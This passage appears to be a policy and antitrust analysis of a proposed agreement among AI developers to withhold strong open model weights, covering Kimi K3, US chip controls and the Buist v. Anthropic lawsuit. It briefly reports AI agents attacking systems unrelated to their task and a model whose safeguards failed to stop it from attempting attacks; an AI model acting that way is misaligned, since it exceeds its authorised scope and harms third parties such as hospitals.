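Meta would give up fairly little by signing, because it already keeps its best models closed. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, but it published Ergo as recently as 1 December and signed the July letter against restricting open weights. Reflection and Mistral, which are smaller, would lose one of their better ways of attracting users by signing.

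If all four Western developers signed, the best open model would still be Moonshot's, which is 84 days ahead of Amazon's. If the four Chinese developers signed and the Western ones didn't, the best open model would be Amazon's, a setback of 84 days. Only the Chinese developers' signatures would therefore cause a delay, and they are the least likely to sign.

If each of the four Chinese developers has an even chance of publishing a model above the threshold within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent. A fifth developer with the same chance would raise it to 97 percent, so that firm's promise to withhold its weights would remove only three percentage points of risk. This calculation assumes the four are independent, but they need similar chips and answer to the same government, so one measure could slow all of them.

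### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In blind comparisons by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that users see. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), but was 95 days behind on Raschka's index. UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the frontier at hacking but better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

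If Meta had signed the example agreement that spring, customers could still have downloaded a model this strong in July. That supports the defenders' claim that outsiders keep the market supplied. But price and trust may make an outsider's weights an imperfect substitute.

K3 was not especially cheap. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A typical task cost about $0.94, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Normally other hosts would undercut the developer once they had the weights, but Moonshot's licence makes that harder. Its earlier K2 licence only required large commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). The requirement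 takes effect at $20 million in annual revenue, a threshold that Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Moonshot then sought up to 30 percent of K3 revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The talks were at an early stage. A customer can avoid the fee by running K3 itself, but Outlook Business's *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that few are likely to do so because of the cost.

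A fee like that makes an open model less effective at holding down the prices of closed models. Suppose again that a task costs a host 2.5 in computing and that customers value the closed model's advantage at 3. A host that pays 30 percent of its revenue in fees must charge 2.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.6, to break even. The closed firm can then charge up to 6.6, compared with 5.5 if the open model carries no fee and 8.5 if no strong open model exists. An outsider with Moonshot's terms would therefore prevent about two thirds of the increase from 5.5 to 8.5.

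Some customers also avoid Chinese models. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more adoption than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. A bank that won't run a Chinese model gains nothing directly from K3, so it would be worse off if an American developer stopped publishing its weights.

### What a partial agreement can still achieve

Suppose the fifth signatory would otherwise have published a model above the threshold at month 6. If an outsider publishes an equally capable model at month 3, the agreement delays nothing, so it neither protects anyone nor entrenches any firm. If the outsider publishes at month 9, the agreement delays public access by three months. If no outsider ever does, the public waits until the agreement expires at month 24, a delay of 18 months. In each case, the agreement can't delay attackers without delaying start-ups by the same amount.

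A short delay could still be worth having even though it harms competition a little. Three months might let a hospital's software suppliers repair serious flaws, while a start-up makes do with a somewhat weaker model. But the delay only helps if somebody uses it to fix flaws, and nothing in the example agreement obliges the signatories to help defenders.

An agreement that left out some developers would probably have delayed open models longer in 2024 than it would now. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out that July. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek V3, released in December, as the next key open model. An agreement that bound Meta but not DeepSeek might therefore have delayed a comparable open model by as much as five months, or less if a release missing from Lambert's timeline came close. By October 2026, Lambert counted more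 than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have outranked the best Western one without the recent releases from Meta and Reflection.

The defenders' best case is an outsider whose model is good enough for customers but less dangerous than the one a signatory withholds. K3 came fairly close, since it was much nearer the frontier in general ability than in hacking. If Meta had withheld a model with stronger hacking skills, most businesses could have used K3, while attackers would have had to wait for a better model. This works only while outsiders' models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, and makers of coding tools need both abilities.

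Even if an agreement doesn't delay the release of capable open models, it can hurt a signatory that used to publish its weights. Developers who would have built on its model build on an outsider's instead, and may not come back when the agreement expires. The switch could also make the open models people use less safe. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without the company's other safeguards, whereas the released version of K3 helped with attacks. Users can remove safety training by training the model further, but many never try.

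If an outsider publishes its weights anyway, the closed firms also have no reason to pay the fifth firm to withhold its own. In the earlier example, they lost 80 to the first strong release and nothing more to later ones. Once Moonshot has published, they have already lost the 80, and the fifth firm would give up whatever it could still earn from its own release. Five firms that cared only about profit would be unlikely to sign unless they expected something other than the agreement to stop the outsiders.

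### What governments could do about outsiders

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. It had considered four ways of doing so the year before, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence
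- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using rules meant to protect domestic supply chains

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea. The options now included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. The voluntary framework it agreed on with developers in August states that it does not restrict open models after release. Officials were still negotiating separately over the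 use of Chinese models.

A ban of this kind would stop customers from using outsiders' models, which would remove the competition that outsiders provide. But, as Amodei argued, it would not stop attackers from using those models.

Measures against distillation target how outside developers train their models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Each company also tries to detect and block such attempts. These efforts seem to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar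 with the matter. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, and says the model's new design lets it match others three or four times its size.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that the US government could use the accusation against Moonshot to justify action against Chinese companies without broadly limiting open weights. Such action would remove the fastest developers outside the agreement while still letting American developers publish weights.

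### The chip rule of November 2026

The third measure limits access to computing power. American export controls already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), describes it as a way to stop developers from using remote access to get around the existing controls.

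According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Data centres that pool their resources count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

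An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, a much smaller model than K3.

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents its computing power and favours overseas providers. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times. The rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

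Longer gaps between releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on release. If Moonshot released a model that close to the frontier every six months and nothing in between, its lag would grow from two months to eight before each new release, and average five. With a 12-month gap, the lag would grow to 14 months and average eight. Smaller updates would shorten the lag, and K3.1 Pro came only 100 days after the K3 weights. But with fewer chips, each release might start further behind.

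### How harmless measures combine

Suppose the agreement ends at month 24, an outsider would publish a model above the threshold at month 3, and the fifth signatory would do so at month 6. A ban would stop American companies from using the outsider's model. Chip controls would delay that model by a year, to month 15, but leave it legal to use.

| | American companies can use such a model from | Attackers can use one from |
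|---|---|---|
| No agreement or measure | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Agreement alone | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Ban alone | Month 6 | Month 3 |
| Agreement and ban | Month 24 | Month 3 |
| Chip controls alone | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Agreement and chip controls | Month 15 | Month 15 |

The agreement has no effect by itself because the outside developer releases its weights first. Once a ban removes that developer from the American market, the same agreement delays American companies by 18 months. Combined with chip controls, it delays them by nine months. A court that examined only the agreement could reasonably find it harmless and miss that it had cut off the only remaining supply.

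Combining the agreement with the ban is much worse than combining it with chip controls. With the ban, American companies wait 21 months longer than they would with neither restraint, while attackers don't wait at all. With chip controls, everyone, including attackers, waits an extra 12 months, so customers get some safety in return. Action against distillation would have roughly the same effect as chip controls if it slowed outsiders as much.

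The outsiders' half of this combination is no longer purely hypothetical. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the American government and American AI companies clamping down at the same time. No agreement to withhold weights exists, but if the five firms signed one in early 2027, they would do so just as the fastest outsider expected to slow down.

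### What would show that signatories wanted this

A signatory that sincerely feared misuse would also want to restrain outsiders, because otherwise its promise protects nobody. Lobbying for restraint is therefore weak evidence of greed, but the measure a firm lobbies for is better evidence. If a firm signed the agreement and privately pressed for a ban on business use, it would be seeking the measure that, according to the table, hurts customers most without hindering attackers. Internal documents showing that the firm made signing conditional on a ban, or forecast the revenue from one, would be even stronger evidence.

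A firm's reaction to milder alternatives would also help show whether its main concern is safety or competition. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes allowing any model into the American market, including Chinese open-weight models, if it passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A signatory worried about dangerous models should accept this more readily than one worried about cheap models. But attackers could still download a model that failed, so a firm sincerely concerned about safety could still think the proposal inadequate.

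The evidence so far is limited. An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI developers or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models, but the source named no company, and "allies" is vague. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that the heads of American developers would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitive threat, but fear of misuse would also give them a reason.

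Dario Amodei has publicly opposed a ban and asked for chip controls and action against distillation, both of which also slow attackers. The chip rule came four months after his July statement, but Morrison Foerster traces the policy to October 2022, so the rule could easily have happened without him. Sharing information on distillation is the clearest case of closed developers acting together in a way that slows outsiders. It also has an innocent explanation, since any company may try to stop others from copying its product, and banks share information about fraud for similar reasons.

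### Firms that stopped publishing by themselves

A firm can stop publishing its best weights without any agreement, as Meta did. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its strongest model, the largest Llama 3.1. In October 2026 it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full but kept both closed. Lambert ranks them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. A few days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a weaker model that Lambert thinks is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta was already selling Muse Spark 1.3.

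OpenAI similarly published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 but generally keeps its most advanced models closed. Moonshot still publishes its best model, but the K3 licence is a partial retreat because the companies best able to serve the model to many customers now need permission.

These decisions make it hard to tell what an agreement would do. Suppose Meta had signed the example agreement in September 2026, with a threshold between Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. Its October releases would have looked like full compliance. Critics could have blamed the agreement for keeping Muse Wonder's weights from the public, and defenders could have credited it for the same result, but Meta withheld those weights without signing anything.

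Comparing signatories with outsiders wouldn't solve the problem, because there are very few of either and their responses to one another would distort the comparison. If Meta stopped publishing weights, Moonshot might publish more to attract Meta's former users, or charge more because it had less competition.

Release plans from before the signing would be more useful. A developer that had prepared a model for publication and then cancelled the release probably did so because of the agreement, whereas one that had already decided to sell access did not change its plans. Test scores of later releases could also help. If a signatory published several models that scored just below the threshold, and had trained or trimmed them to stay there, the threshold was probably keeping it from publishing more capable ones. A wide gap between a signatory's published models and its best model would prove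 very little by itself, because Muse Spark Open was well short of Meta's best model with no threshold in place.

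## How antitrust law would treat the agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Anyone suing the five signatories would have to show that they made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, meaning without considering justifications. They judge the rest under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

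Losing such a case is expensive. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, lists treble damages, follow-on class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal enforcers decide not to. In the earlier pricing example, withholding a strong open model let a closed firm raise its price from 5.5 to 8.5 per task, an overcharge of 3. Treble damages would be 9 per task, more than the customer paid. A plaintiff can also collect the whole sum from any one signatory, which has no right to recover a share from the others. The fifth firm could therefore owe as much as any of the four closed firms, although it never charged the higher price.

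### Agreement or parallel conduct

The five firms signed a document, so a plaintiff could easily prove an agreement. But the firms could get much the same result without a document, and the law would then be more complicated.

Competitors may lawfully watch and imitate one another. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. Plaintiffs need facts that point towards an agreement, such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm unless its rivals did the same. The four closed firms would have kept their weights private whatever their rivals did, so their refusal to publish isn't conduct of that kind. The fifth firm's refusal would look more suspicious, but Meta stopped publishing its best weights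 without any known agreement.

An agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema business sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as addressees. It demanded that they impose a minimum ticket price on cinemas that showed their films later, and they largely complied. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the demand with each other, but each knew that the others had received it and that the plan would work only if the others went along. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy. So if one AI developer publicly invited its rivals to withhold weights, and they publicly accepted and then withheld them, a court might find an agreement even without a contract.

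### From voluntary restraint to a contract

Alaga and Schuett propose several versions of a coordinated pause, in which developers stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. Felstead compares the antitrust risks of these versions, and the same comparison applies to agreements to withhold weights.

| How developers organise a pause | The equivalent for weights | Antitrust risk |
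|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Each firm chooses to keep its strongest weights private | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each contracts separately with a shared auditor | Each firm promises the auditor not to publish a model that fails its tests | Higher, but easier to defend than a contract among rivals |
| They contract with one another | The example agreement | Highest, with a chance of outright condemnation |
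| A statute requires the pause | A statute forbids publishing above the threshold | Very low for firms that merely comply |

The shared auditor makes a pause only somewhat safer because, as Felstead points out, one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work. In the example agreement on weights, by contrast, if a signatory's model fails the test, only that signatory's weights stay private, and the other four can publish any model that passes. A shared auditor should therefore carry less antitrust risk for weights than for a pause.

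Signing separate contracts with an auditor wouldn't remove the antitrust risk. A court would ask whether each firm would have signed if the others had not. If the contracts took effect only once all five firms had signed, the auditor would look like a go-between for competitors who were really making promises to one another. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the go-between as the hub, as the cinema manager was in *Interstate Circuit*.

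Felstead points out that the terms developers need in order to trust each other's restraint would also help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement and what it required. Those terms are a firm commitment to pause, a duty to notify the others, a way to verify compliance and consequences for anyone who defects. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but developers would have little reason to rely on it.

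Withholding weights makes this problem a little easier. Everyone can see when a firm publishes a model, so the signatories don't need to inspect each other or exchange test results or release plans. Their agreement could be a single promise not to publish weights. But without that promise, each firm would be back in the prisoner's dilemma that the agreement was meant to solve, so the legally cautious version also protects the public least.

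### Outright condemnation or a weighing of effects

An agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example of a per se offence. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits because the probability that they harm competition "is so high". A critic would argue that the example agreement plainly limits output, because five competitors that were free to supply customers with downloadable models of any strength have agreed to give up that freedom.

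In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football. A sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, so the Court considered the limits' effects, but it still struck them down.

The signatories could argue for the rule of reason because the agreement restricts only one way of distributing the withheld model, and they may still sell access to it in any quantity. Courts tend to condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they have seen many times, and no court has ruled on a promise to withhold model weights. Courts also usually apply the rule of reason to agreements on product safety standards, because these can help customers. These arguments might not succeed, but a court would probably weigh the effects of the agreement as written.

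That could change if the closed firms paid the fifth firm to sign. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a national company that ran bar exam courses licensed its materials to a Georgia competitor, agreed to stay out of Georgia and took a share of the competitor's revenue. The price of the Georgia course rose from $150 to over $400. The Supreme Court held the deal unlawful on its face. A payment of 55 to a publisher for staying out of the market for strong open models would look uncomfortably similar.

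Courts can also take a middle course and condemn an agreement after a quick look, without a detailed study of the market. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court took this approach to a group of dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' x-rays to insurers. The insurers wanted the x-rays to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that x-rays alone could lead insurers to refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed, but the Court rejected that argument. In the example agreement, competitors also jointly withhold something customers want and say that handing it over would be dangerous. Unlike x-rays, however, model weights could be used to attack a third party, such as a hospital.

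### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Under the full rule of reason, the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The signatories can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

The government's own statements would help the plaintiff with the first step. Gail Slater, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2025 that being able to build on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). If so, an agreement to withhold the strongest open models would plausibly restore part of that barrier.

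But the plaintiff would need evidence that this particular agreement harmed customers. Price competition among the closed firms could keep the harm small. If an outsider such as Moonshot had published a comparable model first, the signatories could show that the agreement did customers no harm, and the plaintiff would probably lose.

The outcome might then depend on the date of the trial, because a court could find considerable harm in an agreement that it could have found harmless two years earlier. If chip controls slowed Moonshot a year after the firms signed, a previously harmless agreement would start to deprive customers of a model. A fixed threshold has a similar effect, because it covers more models every month.

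### Why a safety defence would probably fail

The signatories' best reason for the agreement is that it could prevent a catastrophe. American courts may refuse to consider it.

The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to quote prices until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare bids. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners and that people would die in badly designed buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that a firm that thought its industry should be an exception should ask Congress for one. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and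 services would practically repeal the statute.

That last remark weakens the signatories' case, but the analogy isn't perfect. The engineers said that price competition would make their work dangerous. The signatories worry that criminals could use the product, whatever it costs and however many firms compete to sell it. A ban on publishing dangerous weights looks more like a product safety standard than like a ban on comparing prices. Felstead also suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the two cases differ mostly in scale.

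More recently, in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), which concerned limits on benefits for college athletes, the Supreme Court said that it had repeatedly refused to accept important social goals as an excuse for restraints on competition. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that the enforcement agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition. On this view, if a court or agency accepted AI safety as an excuse, other industries would soon cite social goals of their own.

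The signatories could cite *United States v. Brown University* (1993) in reply. MIT and the eight Ivy League universities had agreed to give scholarships only to students who needed them, and discussed how much to offer each student. A trial judge ruled against the arrangement after a quick look. A federal appeals court sent the case back, saying that the judge should have considered whether the arrangement let more poor students attend. But the universities could describe this as giving customers more choice, and the signatories can't easily make that argument because they would be agreeing to offer customers less.

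The firms could argue that withholding dangerous models helps competition by keeping the market healthy, since a disaster caused by an open model might frighten customers away from AI altogether. That may be true, but it is close to the dentists' and engineers' argument that customers would be better off without something they wanted to buy. The firms could also argue that the promise is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project, the testing body. Courts do allow restraints that a useful collaboration needs, but a body can test models without anyone promising to withhold them.

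### Steel pipes, plastic pipes and safety standards

Even if courts are generally more tolerant of safety standards, they care who writes them. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wires in buildings. These pipes were traditionally steel, but Indian Head made a plastic version and asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic pipe in its electrical code. The association is private, but many state and local governments adopt its code as law.

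An expert panel recommended approving the plastic pipe, and the association's members were to vote on it at their 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes for wiring, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic. They recruited 230, and the plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies hadn't broken any of the association's rules, and they said that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes. A jury still found that they had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before trebling.

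The Supreme Court rejected Allied Tube's argument that influencing a code that governments adopt was lobbying and therefore exempt from antitrust law. The Court said that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. The steel companies had defeated that safeguard by packing the meeting.

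The example agreement does badly by this standard because the signatories choose the score themselves and pay for the body that runs the tests. Start-ups that build on open models have no vote. An internal email showing that the four closed firms had set the score just low enough to catch the fifth firm's next release would be very damaging, even if the tests were sound.

The analogy fails because the steel companies kept a competitor's pipe out of the code, whereas the signatories restrict only their own releases and leave outsiders free to publish what they like. *Allied Tube* would fit much better if cloud companies adopted the signatories' threshold and refused to host an outsider's model, because the outsider would then be in roughly the same position as the plastic pipe maker.

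### The car makers who agreed to clean less

Two cases about car pollution seem similar to the AI agreement at first, because they concern competitors who jointly held back a technology. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies shared patents for free, which removed much of the reward for inventing something better. According to the government, they also agreed to install new devices only on agreed dates, so that no company would go first. The industry presented the arrangement as cooperation against smog.

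The companies settled in October 1969. The consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents to anyone without royalties. They admitted nothing, and no court decided whether they had broken the law. The decree shows what the Justice Department was willing to challenge, but it carries much less weight as precedent than a court ruling would.

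On 8 July 2021, the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW about €875 million in total for a similar arrangement. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The three companies sold diesel cars that injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A car with a bigger tank could inject more AdBlue and clean the exhaust better. At technical meetings from 2009 to 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on the average amount of AdBlue a car would use. Each could then be confident that its competitors would not clean exhaust better than the law required.

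The case was the first in which the Commission punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, with no agreement on prices or market shares. It should worry the signatories, because their agreement also leaves them free to set their own prices. The companies' cars all met the legal limits, so obeying existing safety rules is no defence for an agreement not to compete.

But both groups of car makers agreed to do less to protect the public from their products, so more competition would have meant cleaner air and better cars. The signatories agree to withhold strong weights, which are themselves the source of the danger, so more competition to publish them could make the public less safe. A judge who wanted to protect the public would readily condemn the car makers, but might side with the signatories for the same reason.

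Open weights are also partly a safeguard, so the difference from the car cases isn't complete. Researchers use them to study how models fail, and companies use them to look for flaws in their own software without sending it to anyone else. An agreement to withhold the strongest models would remove some of that protection. The car cases would fit better if a plaintiff could show that defenders would have used a withheld model more than attackers, but they hardly fit a model that could be a real help in making biological weapons.

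### Article 101 in Europe

The Commission decided the car case under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article's first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms, and looser "concerted practices", whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It specifically lists limits on production, markets and technical development. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, as the Commission found in the car case, the Commission doesn't have to measure the effects. This resembles the American per se rule, except that the firms may still try to justify the agreement.

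They do this under the third paragraph, which has four conditions, all of which the firms have to prove. The agreement has to improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers have to get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction has to be indispensable, and the agreement can't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

A safety argument has a better chance in the European Union than in the United States. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission accepted that benefits to society, such as less pollution, can count if customers in the affected market make up a large part of those who benefit. Nearly everyone who uses AI also uses hospitals and banks that attackers might target, so the signatories could at least present the benefit and try to measure it. They would then have to show that the threshold was no lower than it needed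 to be, which would be hard because the five firms had chosen it themselves.

An American exemption wouldn't protect the signatories in Europe. Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that developers wanting a waiver there have "nobody to ask". Since 2004, firms have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions for an exemption, although the Commission occasionally gives informal guidance. A firm that judges wrongly can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

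### Buist v. Anthropic

No court has considered an agreement to withhold weights, but there is already a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. It began with an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Dario Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had started to speed up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

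Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian countries. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

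He knew that the second step could break the law, and wrote in the essay that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he wanted the American government to mediate discussions between companies or at least enable them. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

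Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

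On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They say the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which leaves subscribers with less for their money.

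*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' replies as the acceptance, and write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the July statement on pacing, in which employees of these companies acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they meant to go ahead regardless.

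They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace their individual responsibility with collective restraint. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the companies' fear of AI is fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

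The case has several weak points:

- The statements may not amount to an agreement. Amodei described coordination that he thought needed government help, and it is hard to accept an offer that the person making it says he can't yet lawfully carry out. Altman did promise to match the commitment on outside evaluators, but letting in evaluators is not the same as slowing down.
- The alleged agreement has few terms. A court would want to know how much slower each company had promised to go, from when, and what would happen if it didn't.
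- Much of the conduct may be lawful lobbying. The Supreme Court has protected joint requests for legislation since the early 1960s, even when competitors make them for selfish reasons.
- Harm would be hard to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before anyone could have noticed a slowdown. Four days after that, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models. Subscribers would have to show how good their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement.

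Asking for a waiver is poor evidence of guilt too. A company worried about breaking the law would ask for one, and if courts punished it for asking, other companies would learn not to ask. Altman's remark can also mean that OpenAI planned to do only what was already legal.

Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because several weeks of private work among competitors is harder to explain as lobbying or public debate. If a judge let the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the messages and meeting notes from those weeks. They could also reasonably cite *Interstate Circuit* to answer the objection that nobody signed anything. But the film distributors in that case had imposed the ticket prices the cinema manager asked for, and it is much less clear what the AI companies have done.

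The published accounts of the case date from September and report no ruling or answer from the companies. Defendants in a case like this normally ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before anyone has to hand over documents, and *Twombly* gives them a good basis to do so.

*Buist* concerns how fast the companies develop models. Nobody in the case complains about unpublished weights, and a company could comply with Amodei's proposal while publishing every model it trained. A ruling would still matter to firms considering the example agreement, mainly because it could settle whether public promises are enough to prove a conspiracy. But if the judge dismissed the case because the alleged agreement was too vague, that wouldn't help the five signatories, whose written agreement specifies a score and an end date.

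### The request for a waiver

The developers' attempt to get legal protection has gone badly. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

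Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed the request in October. A moat is business slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable firm, so the administration was accusing the companies of entrenchment. The article describes companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Neither request, as reported, mentions model weights. A waiver for conversations would let the five firms discuss the dangers of publishing weights, but it probably wouldn't let them agree not to publish.

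Critics outside government were just as harsh. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Almost none of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though most would have liked guidance from the enforcement agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

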